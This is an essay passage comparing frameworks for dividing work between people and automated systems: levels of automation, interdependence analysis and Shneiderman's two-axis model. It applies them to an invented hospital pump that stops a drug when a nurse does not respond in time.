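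In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked a target by hand, with partial automation or with full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot kept final control over releasing the weapon. Tracking errors were higher under manual control than with automation, and pilots responded faster to a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. This supports leaving the release to the pilot. However, every condition involved a weapon, so the experiment could not show the effect of harm, because it had no harmless task that might have needed a different level.

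The experiment on automation etiquette and task criticality came closer because it varied the stakes, but it did not vary the time available. A fuller experiment would compare at least two levels of automation, two degrees of harm and two deadlines, which makes at least eight combinations. Until researchers run such experiments, a designer has to rely on the reasoning behind the expected-loss comparison and test the system in its own setting.

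### Kaber's defence of levels

In his 2018 paper, Kaber criticised the evidence for levels but defended the levels themselves. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he finds levels "handy" for designers and thinks researchers should keep them until they have something better. He cites SAE's adoption of driving levels as a sign that people find them useful. He hopes that finer-grained levels would produce better predictions, and accepts that a description of automation has little value for design if nobody can connect it with observed performance.

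Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would help, because it would require even more data. They quote Price, who warned in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines depended on large amounts of human performance data that did not exist and probably never would. They also reject the argument that designers should keep using levels of automation for lack of an alternative, because that argument can discourage the search for one.

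Their practical examples come from aviation and drilling. Several airlines wrote policies with a fixed hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots, but found in practice that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in different combinations. The airlines therefore let pilots choose the appropriate combination without assigning it a level. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

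The airline example is the stronger of the two because it records what organisations learned from using levels, whereas a silent audience at one workshop is weak evidence. But the airlines had difficulty with assigning one level to a whole cockpit, which a designer can avoid by describing each function separately. Jamieson and Skraaning object that such detailed descriptions would no longer support general predictions. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants a theory of automation, but it matters much less to a hospital that only needs to record what one pump does if nobody presses the button.

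Kaber's defence is therefore more convincing for levels as a vocabulary than as a way to predict performance. SAE's levels help engineers and regulators refer to the same division of work, but their popularity does not show that they predict how drivers behave. A shared vocabulary can also narrow a discussion. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that levels give no guidance on whether operators of a highly automated nuclear plant should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest, or on which crew member should communicate with them.

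Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to build prototypes, test them with experienced operators in realistic simulators and draw design principles from the results. Their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), list simulator studies of automation going back to 1997. This approach can capture harm and urgency well if the scenarios include dangerous errors and short deadlines. But it has no rule for choosing those scenarios, and it is little help before there is a prototype.

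### Mapping how the person and the machine depend on each other

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich propose a more structured alternative in *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018). They argue that designers should pay less attention to how much work the machine takes over and more to how the person and the machine rely on each other while they work. Their method, interdependence analysis, has four main steps:

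1. Divide the task into small pieces of work and identify the abilities each one requires.
2. For each piece, rate whether the person and the machine could do it alone, and how reliably.
3. Rate whether help from the other is necessary, would merely improve the result or is impossible.
4. Work out what each needs to see, predict or direct in the other's work for that help to be possible, and design the system to provide it.

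The table applies a simplified version to the invented pump.

| Piece of work | Can the pump do it alone? | Can the nurse do it alone? | What the design should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the breathing | Yes, until the sensor slips | Only at the bedside | A warning when the sensor's signal is poor |
| Judge whether the patient or the sensor is at fault | Not reliably | Usually, if she has enough information | A recent graph of the breathing that she can see before reaching the room |
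| Find out whether help is coming | No | Yes | A button on her phone to report that she is on her way |
| Stop the drug | Yes, unless the pump has frozen | Yes, at the bedside | A clamp on the tube that works without the pump |
| Check that the drug has stopped | Only with a flow sensor | Only by looking | A display of the measured flow |
| Restart the drug after a false alarm | Not safely | Yes | A record of how long the drug was off |

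Levels 5 and 6 have almost the same table, because most of these needs do not depend on what happens when the countdown ends. The table shows that the nurse's right to cancel is of little use if she has to walk to the bed before she can judge the alarm. Suppose she could see the breathing graph and control the pump from her phone, and that this let her decide in time for 90% of alarms instead of 70%, judging them as well as she would at the bedside. Without any change of level, the average loss would fall by more than half at level 5, from 7.1 to 3.3, and from 2.18 to 1.66 at level 6.

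The button a nurse presses to report that she is on her way needs more careful design. Pressing it would show other nurses that somebody is responding. But if it also extended the countdown, and the nurse then paused to help another patient, the drug might not be stopped in time. The pump should therefore never extend the countdown beyond the last moment when stopping the drug still helps.

Interdependence analysis helps with urgency mainly by showing where a person loses time and how the machine could save it. It does not compare the time needed with the time available, so the designer still needs a time budget. It covers how reliably each party can do a piece of work, but not how much harm a failure would cause. An unreliable clamp could lead to a death, while an unreliable record of how long the drug was off might cause only inconvenience. A designer can add columns for the harm of each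 failure and its deadline.

### Separate axes for automation and human control

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, disagrees with Johnson and colleagues about treating computers as partners, but shares their objection to a single scale. He places human control on one axis and computer automation on another, so a system can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, adjusts focus and exposure automatically while the user frames the picture, chooses the settings and can correct the focus.

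Shneiderman illustrates the four combinations with devices that deliver pain relief:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and the device limits how often and how much | The patient requests a dose, and the device uses sensors and medical data to choose a safe amount |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses the doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |

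The design with a trigger typically blocks another dose for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman favours the design with high automation and high control, which also explains the limits to the patient and reports to a hospital control centre that monitors hundreds of devices. The table shows possibilities that a single scale can hide, such as adding sensors to a pump while leaving the trigger with the patient.

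This framework covers harm and urgency more clearly than the definitions of the ten levels do. Shneiderman divides applications into consumer, consequential (such as medical and financial advice) and life-critical, which need rapid action and may have irreversible effects. He notes that people using consequential systems may have time to think about a recommendation or consult a colleague. He accepts high automation with little human control for devices that must act before anyone can intervene, such as airbags and pacemakers, but only with extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He warns against excessive automation and also against excessive human control, which can allow deadly mistakes.

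The framework does not define how little time justifies automatic action or how much harm makes a system life-critical. It also links great harm with rapid action, although some life-threatening decisions, such as planning cancer treatment, can take days. Shneiderman himself calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, two reviewers could place the same pump at different points on both axes.

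His framework is most useful for improving a whole product and less useful for one urgent decision, because if nobody responds, the invented pump must either stop the drug or keep it flowing, however many controls the nurse has. Someone at the control centre could respond when the nurse is busy. But a person watching hundreds of pumps may get several alarms at once, so the hospital would have to measure how long the centre takes to respond at its busiest before relying on it.
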